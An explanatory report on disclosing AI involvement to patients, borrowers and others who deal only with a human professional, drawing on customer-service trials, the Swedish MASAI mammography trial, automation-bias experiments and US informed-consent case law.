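# Disclosing AI Involvement to People Who Deal Only with a Human Intermediary

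## When a human stands between the AI and the person affected

In many workplaces, an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces a score, a recommendation or a draft, and a person decides what to do with it. Those affected, such as patients or borrowers, usually deal only with that person. Disclosure of AI involvement means telling them that AI played or will play a part. Whether anyone owes them that information is an open question, and different professions have answered it differently.

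An AI-assisted decision is one that a human makes or signs after an AI system has sorted, scored, recommended or drafted something relevant to it. The human intermediary is the professional or official who receives the AI output and deals with the affected person. The affected person bears the effects of the decision but does not use the AI system. Solely automated decisions, in which no human has a meaningful part, are different and have their own law.

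### A chatbot and an employee with a chatbot's suggestions

Customer service is a simple example of the difference. On Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform, a customer who wants a refund first meets a chatbot, which looks up the order and offers solutions from a set list. If that fails, the platform can pass the customer to a human agent in the same chat window. In early 2024, Alibaba ran a trial with 5,940 of these agents and gave about half of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the assistant displayed a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed next step in a box that only the agent could see. The agent could send either with one click, copy and edit it, or ignore it and type something else.

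A customer talking to the agent may be reading sentences that a language model wrote word for word. Unless the company adds a notice, the customer has no sign that AI is involved, whereas someone talking to the chatbot has a chance of noticing. Guessing would not help much. Agents with the assistant used a suggestion in roughly a fifth of their chats, but about 18 percent of these agents never used one and 6 percent used one every time. When agents did take a suggestion, they sent it unedited about three times as often as they edited it.

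The assistant still affected the customers, who wrote shorter messages, uploaded fewer pictures and replied more often with a brief yes. Access to the assistant raised average ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, though customers came back with the same problem about as often as before. Among agents who had started with the highest ratings, ratings fell and more customers had to return within three days. The same arrangement appears in hospitals and banks, where the stakes can be higher than a refund or a late parcel.

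The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that this rule does not cover service staff who use AI assistance tools. Talkdesk, a contact-centre software vendor, makes nearly the same distinction in its advice to clients. It recommends a notice for people who chat with an AI agent. For tools that only employees use, such as automatic activity summaries, an icon alerts the employee. But Talkdesk also suggests a notice on text that an AI tool has rewritten for a human agent.

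### The chain from developer to affected person

In the simplest case, a developer builds the system, an organisation decides to use it, a human intermediary reads the output, and the affected person receives the decision. EU law calls the developer who markets a system its provider, and the organisation that uses it under its own authority its deployer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, employees who follow the organisation's instructions do not count as separate deployers, so the person who deals with the public often does not carry the deployer's legal duties.

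Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied a chain of this kind from end to end. An AI firm supplied a chat assistant to a large American software company, whose support agents answered technical questions from small business owners in the United States. The study covered 5,172 agents, most of them outside the country and some working for subcontractors. What each party knew shrank at every step:

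- The AI firm knew how it had trained the system. It gave extra weight to conversations that the best agents had handled, and it favoured replies that expressed empathy.
- The software company knew which agents had access, and it tracked how quickly they finished chats and how many problems they solved.
- The agents had a three-hour training session and then saw suggestions on their screens. Where the system had too little training data on a topic, they saw none.
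- The customers saw the reply. Someone who read "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" could not tell from the chat whether the agent had thought of the phrase or the system had learned that it goes with good outcomes.

The same pattern appears in medicine. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) asked 51 patients at a Belgian university hospital whether AI had been used in their own diagnosis. Four said yes, 35 said no and 12 were not sure. These answers are patients’ beliefs, not records of AI use, so some of the 35 may be wrong. The physicians were somewhat better placed, but they expected to be held responsible for the outcome despite having no control over how the systems were designed.

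Real chains often have more than four links. Susan Shelmerdine, a consultant radiologist in Britain's National Health Service, told the technology site TechRound that the person who uses the AI is sometimes not the one who has the relationship with the patient. Radiologists do not always meet the people whose scans they read. The doctor who sees the patient may therefore know little about the software, and the colleague who knows about it may never get a chance to tell the patient.

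*Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) describes decision makers such as physicians as buffers between AI recommendations and more vulnerable people. This protection works only if the decision maker can recognise a bad recommendation and has reason to resist it, and the same paper points to settings in which decision makers have no incentive to take the affected person's side. Whether the affected person knows about the AI is a separate matter. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025) proposes automating the rights assessments that EU law requires of some organisations. In its example of automated passport control, an immigration officer is the system's user and the passenger is its subject, and the assessment includes a separate item for whether the passenger is informed.

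### Three cases

When a patient has a scan, software may outline or measure suspicious regions, or it may propose a diagnosis. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) calls the first descriptive support and the second diagnostic support. The doctor may look at the images before seeing the AI output or look at both together. These all look the same to the patient. Outside emergencies, the patient usually has days or weeks to ask questions, get a second opinion or decline a treatment. The images also remain available after the decision, so another radiologist can read them afresh.

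When someone applies for a loan, a model turns the application and credit history into a score, which a loan officer sees before approving the loan, refusing it or changing its terms. The applicant generally has time and can try another lender, although that lender may rely on a similar score. An applicant who learns the reasons for the result can realistically contest it, for example by finding a wrong entry in the credit file, correcting it and sending it back.

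Air traffic control leaves far less room to contest a decision. Suppose a controller uses an AI tool that predicts conflicts between flight paths or proposes a landing order, then gives a pilot an instruction by radio. The pilot is affected by the instruction but, unusually, is also a trained professional who can query it, or refuse it if it would endanger the aircraft. The pilot may have only seconds to do so. Passengers deal with the airline and its crew, never with the controller. Once the doors close, they cannot contest an instruction in time to change it, though they can complain or sue after the flight.

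These differences affect what disclosure could accomplish. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* argues for disclosure on the practical ground that patients who know AI contributed to a scan can ask better questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Much of this applies to the loan applicant but almost none of it to a passenger in mid-flight. A case for telling passengers would therefore need another basis, perhaps the choice whether to fly at all or the public's interest in how airspace is run.

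### Disclosure, explanation, consent and a human decision

People who say patients or borrowers "should be told" can mean at least four things, and an organisation can grant one without the others.

Disclosure provides the least information. It is a notice that AI was or will be involved, and one sentence on a radiology report would be enough.

An explanation goes further than a notice by describing the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision. People tend to want this once they learn that a system exists. *Information That Matters* (2024) collected questions from people without AI expertise whom algorithmic decisions could affect. They asked why the system had been introduced, who was responsible for it, what data it used, who would operate it and whether it was right to deploy it at all. A notice that AI was involved answers none of these questions. Conversely, a lender could list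 its reasons for a refusal without disclosing that a model contributed to them.

Consent means asking permission, which has a point only if the person can say no. In medicine, "consent for medical AI" can refer to three issues, which *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* separates into agreement to the treatment itself, whether the AI's role is material to that agreement, and lawful use of the patient's data. Surveys that find support for "transparency" seldom establish which of these people have in mind. AuntMinnie's *Most patients want to know if AI being used for imaging reports*, a trade-press account of one such survey, reports that the researchers had this problem with the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which stressed notice and explanation but did not clearly define whether that meant a standard notification or informed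 consent. Refusal can also be impractical. Shelmerdine said that radiologists cannot remove the AI interpretation from selected scans. A hospital in that position can inform its patients but has little to offer one who refuses.

A separate right, to a human decision, is hard to interpret when a human intermediary uses AI. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* discusses a proposed EU charter of digital patients' rights, which would give patients a right not to be subject to automated medical decision-making and a right to meaningful human contact. A radiologist who reads the scan and signs the report appears to satisfy the first right, but a patient who objects to AI may want a decision made without it. In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms of this request. Patients may ask the clinic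 to refrain from putting their personal data into a language model or using the model in the consultation, and they think this request can carry considerable ethical weight. They find it harder to justify a request that the hospital maintain a parallel service without AI, which would require staff, time and infrastructure.

In practice, the other three depend on disclosure, because people cannot refuse a system or ask what it did without knowing about it.

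### Tool or participant

On one view, AI is another of the professional's tools. The professional chooses it, knows its limits and answers for the result, and the affected person's relationship is with the professional. One patient in the Belgian study said, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me," and added that he does not ask a plumber which tools he brings. A similar comparison, to a surgeon's choice of suture, came up in the focus groups behind *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*. People who hold this view may still care about patients. Some physicians whom Koshmanova and colleagues interviewed worried that mentioning AI would make a clear report confusing or alarm people over findings the doctor had already judged unimportant.

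On the other view, AI takes part in the judgement itself. Unlike a scalpel, some AI systems propose diagnoses. Another patient in the Belgian study wanted to be told so that he would know that the physician's opinion "has also been influenced by artificial intelligence". A focus-group participant in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* said much the same about a finding on a scan, "I would want to know if it was found by the AI." Temsah and colleagues see a closer comparison with trainees who help in an operation, or with one member of a clinical team standing in for another. Patients have a recognised interest in knowing who takes a meaningful part in their care. Temsah and colleagues concede that the comparison has a weakness, because a language model may be used for record-keeping, the literature search and the treatment options all at once, which makes it hard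 to say where background infrastructure ends and participation begins.

Whether people see AI as a tool or a participant does not always determine whether they favour disclosing it. In *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship*, a family doctor compared AI to "any other tool that we use", yet the physicians in that study generally favoured telling patients about it. Someone who regards a diagnostic system as a participant could still see no need to mention software that sharpens an image. People disagree partly about what a professional owes to someone who trusts them, which is a question of values, and partly about how far the AI's output changes the professional's decision, which researchers can test.

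## How AI output shapes the human's decision

An AI system can influence a decision before it recommends anything, for example by changing which case a professional opens first. Six kinds of influence are common, and each gives the professional something different to check. Many products combine several.

### From the queue to the wording

Software can sort a queue, for instance by putting the most suspicious scans at the top of a radiologist's list. The radiologist still sees each scan in full and can judge it without help. The order is harder to check, because a radiologist starting at the top does not know whether an urgent case is waiting near the bottom. A scan's position is also a hint about what the software found.

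Filtering removes cases or information altogether. A loan officer who sees only the applications a model has passed can examine those closely, but will never notice a good applicant the model screened out. To find such applicants, someone would have to read a sample of the rejected files, and the organisation usually decides whether that happens.

Highlighting draws attention to part of the evidence, such as a shadow on an X-ray. The radiologist can judge the marked spot and search the rest of the image, though perhaps less carefully than without the mark. The mark shows little about how the software chose it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, cautions that even a plausible heatmap, which colours the areas that supposedly mattered most, may not reflect how the system reached its result.

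An AI score reduces the evidence to a number. A loan officer can check the inputs, such as the applicant's recorded income, and a radiologist can reread the image, but neither can normally recompute the score or tell how much each input contributed. To disagree with the score, they have to form their own judgement and trust it over the score.

A proposed answer, such as a diagnosis or a landing order, is easier to test, provided the professional has the evidence and the time. But a proposal can also affect which evidence the professional collects. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians received diagnostic suggestions while they were still questioning the patient. If a suggestion makes a question seem unnecessary, the physician may never ask it and will have no answer to review later.

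AI drafting often comes after the human's decision. Some doctors, for example, use software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. The doctor can check the draft against memory or, if the clinic keeps one, a recording, though a missing remark is harder to spot than a false one. *The doctor's blind spot*, an online essay by mlib, reports that roughly 30 percent of physician practices have adopted such tools and that about 95 percent of the notes in one pilot had no significant errors. The remaining notes are a reason to read every draft, but people often pass drafts on unedited, as the Taobao agents did.

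### Before or after the professional's own judgement

The timing of the AI output matters as well as its content. The professional may see it alongside the evidence (concurrent use) or only after forming a judgement (sequential use). Schaffernak and colleagues found that patients also care about this difference.

Concurrent use risks making the AI output the starting point for the human's decision. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. Explanations from a language model had a particularly strong effect on physicians when shown first.

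More deference to the AI does not necessarily make decisions worse, since the AI may be right. In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose cases with an AI opinion that came either before or after their own. In both arrangements, the system then produced a synthesis of the two views. They report 85 percent accuracy when the AI went first and 82 percent when it went second, against 75 percent with traditional resources. Putting the AI first did no visible harm on average, but the average could hide harm in cases where the AI was wrong, and the synthesis may have offset some of the effect of order.

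Another advantage of sequential use is that it can leave a record. The thyroid review recommends writing down the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, so that a hospital can count how often the AI turned a correct answer into an incorrect one, and the reverse. Concurrent use leaves no initial decision to write down, and even the professional may not know afterwards what he or she would have decided alone.

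### The Swedish mammography trial

A Swedish trial called Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) shows how several of these influences work together. Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 to breast screening, and two radiologists normally read each woman's X-rays. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the AI-supported procedure:

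1. Software called Transpara analysed the X-rays and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. An examination with a score of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist. A score of 10 sent it to two, and the second could see what the first had concluded.
3. The radiologist saw the score from the start, both in the worklist and on the image screen. For scores of 8 to 10 the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists read the images without the marks first and then with them.
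4. The software flagged roughly the top 1 percent as extra high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
5. The radiologist decided whether to recall the woman, and could first take a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided jointly.

So radiologists used the score concurrently and the marks sequentially within the same reading. Of roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 92 percent had scores of 1 to 9. For nearly all of them, one radiologist read the images instead of the usual two.

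Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists, and write that they designed the procedure "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a scan was low risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high risk.

The women learned about the trial from their screening invitation and from text message reminders, which linked to a website with details in Swedish and English. They could opt out at the appointment and have the usual double reading instead. The Swedish Ethical Review Authority waived written consent. Of the 106,106 women who came for screening, 172 (0.2 percent) opted out. This low rate is hard to interpret, because some women may have welcomed the AI and others may not have read the invitation closely. In Norway's trial of AI in breast screening, by contrast, the Norwegian Institute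 of Public Health's *Consent to study participation AIMS Norway* asks for written consent.

Women who stayed in the Swedish trial knew that AI might be involved but not whether it was. According to the trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), neither they nor the staff taking the images knew which group they were in, although the radiologists did. The women could not have told from the examination either. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* notes that a woman experiences "no noticeable difference", since AI is used only when someone reads the images. Many Swedish regions have since begun to introduce the method.

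In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29 percent. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 with AI and 765 without. Radiologists made 44.2 percent fewer readings in the AI group (61,248, compared with 109,692).

The full results followed in January 2026. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results ruled out a 20 percent increase, the limit the researchers had set. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and was equally good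 at clearing healthy women.

Lång and colleagues took the steady rate of false alarms as a sign that the scores had not caused harmful over-reliance. But a radiologist falsely reassured by a low score will miss cancers, which do not show up as false alarms. Interval cancers are a better test of this kind of over-reliance, and they did not increase. The trial cannot show how often a score changed a radiologist's mind, because it compared two whole procedures. Its findings also come from one AI product, used by mostly experienced radiologists in one country.

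Other screening programmes could withhold the AI result until after the first judgement. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read the images without seeing the AI result. If the AI score was high enough, the case then went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious.

### When the AI is wrong

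Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes acting on wrong advice from failing to act because the system gave no prompt. Most experiments test the first by giving professionals deliberately wrong advice and counting how many follow it.

Some of the largest effects come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and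 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. These gaps include any help that the right suggestions gave, as well as any harm from the wrong ones. The test was also severe, because almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong.

Training in AI does not seem to remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan recruited physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received unaltered recommendations, while the other received recommendations with errors in three of the six cases. Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, reports that the group with unaltered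 advice was 84.9 percent accurate and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower. Both groups had AI advice, so this gap measures the harm from errors in the advice, although Patel presents it as the harm from using AI. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians the evidence they needed to catch an AI system's error. They recruited the physicians online and asked each to treat 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease. The AI system had supposedly classed half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision to give or withhold the drug, the physician saw whether the patient recovered.

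In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug worked equally well for everyone, raising the recovery rate from 20 to 70 percent. The physicians gave it to 89 percent of the patients labelled highly sensitive but to 56 percent of the others, a large effect (Cohen's d = 0.91). Nearly half of the patients with the less favourable label therefore went without a drug that would have more than tripled their chance of recovery.

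In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78 percent of one group and 37 percent of the other (a Cohen's d of 0.95). On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 on average, when the correct rating for both groups was zero.

Part of the explanation may be that following a label limits what a person can learn about it, since a physician who rarely treats a group sees few results of treating it. Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the system may have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the patients and nobody told them whether the system had been validated. The experiments also had no group with labels from a human colleague, so they do not show that AI labels influence people more than human labels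 would. They do show that a professional can follow a system despite being free to override it and seeing evidence against it.

The size of the effect varies widely. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5 percent of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40 percent when it did not. Adding explanations to the system's output may not solve the problem. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a randomised study in which a biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy and explanations did not fully restore it.

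### When professionals ignore the AI

Professionals also often reject AI output. In MASAI, radiologists recalled only 38.9 percent of the women whom the software had flagged as extra high risk, although they had been instructed to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Hernström and colleagues see this as evidence that it is important for radiologists to make the final decision. If the radiologists had recalled every flagged woman, there would have been many more false alarms.

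Sometimes people ignore advice that would have helped. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI from Population Statistics to Individual Care* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with the model and 74 percent for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model either rejected good answers or did not ask the questions that would have produced them.

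*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* cites a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice overall, but relied on it more when it was correct. The paper's own participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted these less on average than the correct ones. People may therefore accept advice they doubt, perhaps because checking it takes effort or because they can't check it independently.

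Doctors can catch errors too. In the trial behind *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported that 6.5 percent of the AI's responses contained clinically significant fabrications, and identified most of them. Cardiologists who worked with the AI made fewer errors overall.

These results do not show whether professionals rely on AI too much or too little. Experience helps, but even experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment made large errors. A hospital or bank would have to measure how often its own staff catch its own system's mistakes before telling anyone that they routinely do.

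### How far a human made the decision

When AI sorts a queue, it is fair to say that "a human made the decision" on a case, provided that the professional reaches it in time. This is false for an applicant removed by a filter, because nobody looked at the application. The MASAI trial falls in between. A radiologist decided whether to recall each woman, but for most women nobody considered individually whether a second radiologist should look at the mammogram. People had written the rule for this, and the AI's score determined how it applied to each woman. The radiologist could still ask for a joint meeting with a colleague.

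When AI provides highlights or scores, saying that the professional decided is most accurate if the professional judged the evidence before seeing them. A radiologist who reads an image, then turns on the AI's marks and changes nothing, has made the decision in the ordinary sense. A radiologist who knows the score from the start has also made a decision, but in MASAI the researchers showed the score in order to influence that decision. In that case, "A radiologist decided, knowing the AI's risk score" would be more accurate and only slightly longer.

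A doctor who reaches a diagnosis, compares it with the AI's and can explain why they differ has clearly made the decision. If the doctor instead approves the AI's proposal without examining the evidence, they may contribute little more than a signature, and some laws treat such a decision differently. The records can look identical in both cases unless someone has kept the doctor's initial judgement.

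When a model drafts the explanation for a decision, the stated reasons may differ from the ones the human acted on. For example, a loan officer might decide to refuse an application and then sign a letter whose reasons a model wrote. An applicant who disputes those reasons may be disputing something the officer never considered.

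## Does informed consent require telling people?

Doctors need a patient's agreement before treatment, and under the doctrine of informed consent, that agreement is valid only if the patient knew enough to choose. If that includes knowing AI was involved, a doctor who doesn't disclose it may not have valid consent. The doctrine is medical, so it offers little to loan applicants or airline passengers. In the United States, judges developed much of it case by case, and lawyers disagree about what those cases imply for AI.

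### The test of material information

The best-known test comes from *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI clerk-typist, had severe pain between his shoulder blades. His neurosurgeon, William Spence, recommended removing part of a vertebra but did not mention that about 1 percent of these operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence answered "not anymore than any other operation". A day after the surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. He still needed crutches when the case came to trial nine years later.

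Spence testified that mentioning the risk would have been bad practice, because it might deter patients from surgery they needed. Most American courts at the time required doctors to disclose only what other doctors customarily told their patients. The D.C. Circuit rejected this standard because it would let the profession control how much patients had a right to know. It held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position "would be likely to attach significance" to it when deciding whether to have the treatment. Doctors must disclose material risks, the alternatives, and what is likely to happen without treatment.

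The court limited the duty to disclose in several ways. It based the duty on what a reasonable person would want to know, rather than what the actual patient would, because doctors cannot read minds. Doctors need not mention dangers that people of average sophistication already know about, and in an emergency they may treat an unconscious patient without disclosing the risks first. They may also withhold information that would itself harm the patient, but not merely because the patient might refuse treatment. A patient who sues must prove that the doctor failed to disclose a risk, that the risk came about, and that a prudent person who knew of it would have declined the treatment.

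American states have since split about evenly between this patient-based test and the older test, which is based on what a reasonable doctor would disclose. Some states also limit the duty to surgery and other invasive procedures.

### A recommendation to remove the prostate

*Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) applies these rules to an imaginary patient with prostate cancer. The patient can have his prostate removed or choose active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the tumour and treat it only if it progresses. His physician recommends surgery and explains its steps, benefits and risks, including erectile dysfunction and incontinence. She does not tell him that she based her recommendation on an AI system's analysis of his age, tumour size and other details in his health record.

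Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, concludes that the physician has probably met her legal duty. His main reason is that doctors never list everything that shaped their advice. A physician may draw on a half-remembered lecture, the habits of colleagues she trained with, recent journal articles and the outcomes of her last 30 patients. The law does not require her to list these, and most patients would find it odd if she did. If AI is one more input of this kind, a court is unlikely to treat it differently under either test.

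One objection is that some AI systems are opaque in a way that patients should be told about, since even their developers cannot explain them, and a patient would certainly want to know if a physician had consulted a horoscope. Cohen replies that the problem with a horoscope is the lack of good grounds for trusting it. Doctors recommend aspirin without telling patients that they cannot explain how it works, and they prescribe most drugs because a regulator has approved them, without knowing the details of the trials. By the same reasoning, an AI system with regulatory approval or good test results needs no special mention, but one with neither might.

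Cohen also doubts that disclosure would achieve much. A vague sentence about machine learning would meet a formal requirement but tell the patient very little, while a full account would take time and could distract from the risks of the surgery. If the AI's advice is better on average, patients who distrust it may turn down treatment that would help them. The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar argument when Spence used it to justify not mentioning the risk of paralysis. The argument is stronger as a reason for a legislature not to create a new duty than as an excuse for withholding information already known to be material.

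Even a patient who convinced a court that the AI was material could easily lose. Suppose the operation leaves Cohen's patient incontinent. The physician had explained that risk, but had not told him that the advice came from an AI system, which might have been wrong about him. He would need evidence that it was wrong, and he would have to show that a prudent man who knew about the AI would have chosen surveillance. Cohen expects requirements like these to defeat most claims, although he notes that even a remote threat of liability has often led doctors to adopt new guidelines.

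### Where the duty is more plausible

Cohen sees a better case for disclosure in four situations, though he finds none of them certain under existing law:

- The patient asks whether AI contributed to the advice, and the physician misleads him.
- The AI has a dominant role, for instance because the physician adopts its recommendations automatically.
- The hospital uses the AI for something other than the patient's health, such as cutting costs.
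- The physician lacks good grounds for believing that the AI gives good advice.

*Moore v. Regents of California* (1990) gives the cost-cutting example some support. A physician removed a patient's spleen without disclosing that he planned to develop a cell line from it. California's Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose personal interests that may affect their medical judgement. A hospital's wish to save money is a similar outside interest, but Cohen warns that courts have seldom accepted consent claims about financial pressure on doctors.

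The last situation can arise for some patients and not others. Cohen describes an AI system that recommends breast cancer treatment but was trained on data from too few African-American women. Its advice may be less accurate for them, and a physician could tell them so before relying on it. This example fits *Canterbury* unusually well because the undisclosed fact is a risk to the patient herself. But physicians may not know for which groups a system is less accurate, and Cohen suggests that regulators could address the problem before the system reaches a clinic.

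If courts or legislatures changed the law, Cohen would favour disclosure in two kinds of case. One, again, is when there are no good grounds for trusting the AI. The other is when the physician is not free to disregard it, because of hospital policy or because an insurer will pay only for what the AI recommends. The patient then believes he is getting the physician's judgement when the hospital or insurer has already restricted it.

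Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, reached a similar view five years later. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), she says that current doctrine does not necessarily impose a duty to disclose AI use in most cases, and that there is little case law. Her exceptions are when a patient asks directly and when the AI's role is material to a surgical or treatment decision. The second exception doesn't settle when AI use must be disclosed, since materiality is what the test is meant to establish. Her proposal of "proportionate transparency" is more helpful. Under this approach, the more the AI influences a treatment decision, the greater the physician's duty to explain it.

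A chapter of *Data over dialogue* (2025) reviews Cohen's arguments and concludes that the case for several narrow legal duties to disclose is stronger than he thinks.

### Non-human judgement as a material fact

*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez, 2026), a Note in the *Michigan Law Review*, takes the argument much further. It starts from the same *Canterbury* test and concludes that non-human judgement is itself a material fact, whether or not it adds risk.

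According to Rodriguez, consent law assumes that a human mind makes the diagnosis and could in principle explain it. Courts already treat the decision maker's identity and role as relevant to a patient's autonomy when one surgeon replaces another, when a trainee takes part, or when a hospital outsources the reading of a scan. Rodriguez argues that AI systems now guide radiologists so much that they can in effect co-author a diagnosis. So a patient who does not know about the AI lacks the same kind of information as one who does not know about a substitute surgeon.

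Rodriguez proposes an Algorithmic Disclosure Rule that would require doctors to acknowledge AI once it "crosses from background tool to meaningful participant" in a diagnosis or treatment decision. They would not have to explain how the system works, let patients veto it or offer a purely human alternative. Professional bodies, hospitals and regulators could introduce the rule through guidance, internal policy and product labels, and hospitals could build it into the decision aids they give patients. Radiology is the main example, but Rodriguez expects the rule to extend to pathology, cancer care and general decision support.

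A sentence or two could often satisfy this demand. In Cohen's example, the physician would also tell the patient that she had used an AI system and that it had recommended surgery. A rule like this is much less vulnerable to Cohen's worry about the time a full account would take, but more vulnerable to his worry about empty notices.

### Does the comparison with a substitute surgeon hold?

The best-known substitution case is *Perna v. Pirozzi*, which New Jersey's Supreme Court decided in 1983. As Cohen recounts it, a patient with kidney stones said he had asked for Dr Pirozzi, whose name was on the consent form. Two colleagues from the same practice operated while Pirozzi was off duty. The court held that patients have a right to know who will operate, and that a surgeon who lets someone else operate without the patient's consent breaches a legal obligation. It added that a claim might still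 fail if the patient suffered no damage.

*Perna* supports Rodriguez because the court cared about who did the work and did not suggest that the substitutes were less skilled. But the patient in *Perna* had agreed to one surgeon and got another, while Cohen's prostate patient got a recommendation from the physician he was seeing. Her undisclosed use of AI is a smaller departure from what he had agreed to, unless she simply passed on the AI's answer.

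A later case, *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), is less helpful to Rodriguez. Oklahoma's Supreme Court required a surgeon to obtain consent before letting a non-doctor perform significant parts of a hysterectomy. The court tied this duty to a heightened risk of injury. AI assistance seems similar to such delegation, but an AI system that makes diagnoses more accurate lowers the risk. A patient relying on *Hurley* would therefore need some evidence that the AI had made his care more dangerous.

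Both cases also concern people who cut into a patient's body, whereas software that recommends an operation does not touch the patient. Touching someone without permission is battery, and a patient can win a battery claim without proving harm. In *Grabowski v. Quigley*, a Pennsylvania court allowed such a claim after another doctor had begun a back operation before the patient's chosen surgeon arrived. Cohen suspects that patients expect their chosen doctor to perform the treatment herself more than they expect her to do all the thinking alone.

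Cohen therefore considers versions of the story that involve only advice. In one, a patient consults a famous diagnostician, but a junior colleague secretly makes the diagnosis. Cohen thinks a claim might succeed in that case, at least in a state that does not limit the duty to surgery. In another, a young doctor phones a senior mentor, who tells him that his diagnosis is wrong. The young doctor adopts the mentor's view without quite understanding it and does not tell the patient about the call. Cohen is not sure this doctor has done anything wrong if he has good reason to trust the mentor.

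Calling a mentor is the closest match for most AI assistance, because the patient's own doctor stays in charge but gives a different answer after outside advice. Anyone who thinks the patient has no right to hear about the phone call needs a further reason to treat software differently. One possible reason is that the mentor is a doctor with professional duties who could be asked to explain the advice. But this reason concerns who is accountable for the decision, and consent is only part of that question.

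The comparison with trainees gives Rodriguez better support. The *Perna* court mentioned patients who agree to an operation by a supervised resident (a doctor in specialist training) and patients who accept any member of a group practice as their surgeon. In both examples, the patient learns about the arrangement in advance but not who did what at each stage. If AI is comparable, consent may require only a general statement before treatment.

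Rodriguez's opening example has a timing problem. A doctor tells a patient that an MRI scan shows no tumour, and weeks later the patient learns that an algorithm ruled out the cancer. Many people would feel deceived. But under *Canterbury* the duty to disclose arises when a patient has to decide about a treatment, and a patient with a clear scan has no treatment to accept or refuse. The patient might have sought a second reading, which is a real choice but not the kind the court was protecting. Cohen's prostate patient fits consent law more easily, because he still has to choose between surgery and surveillance.

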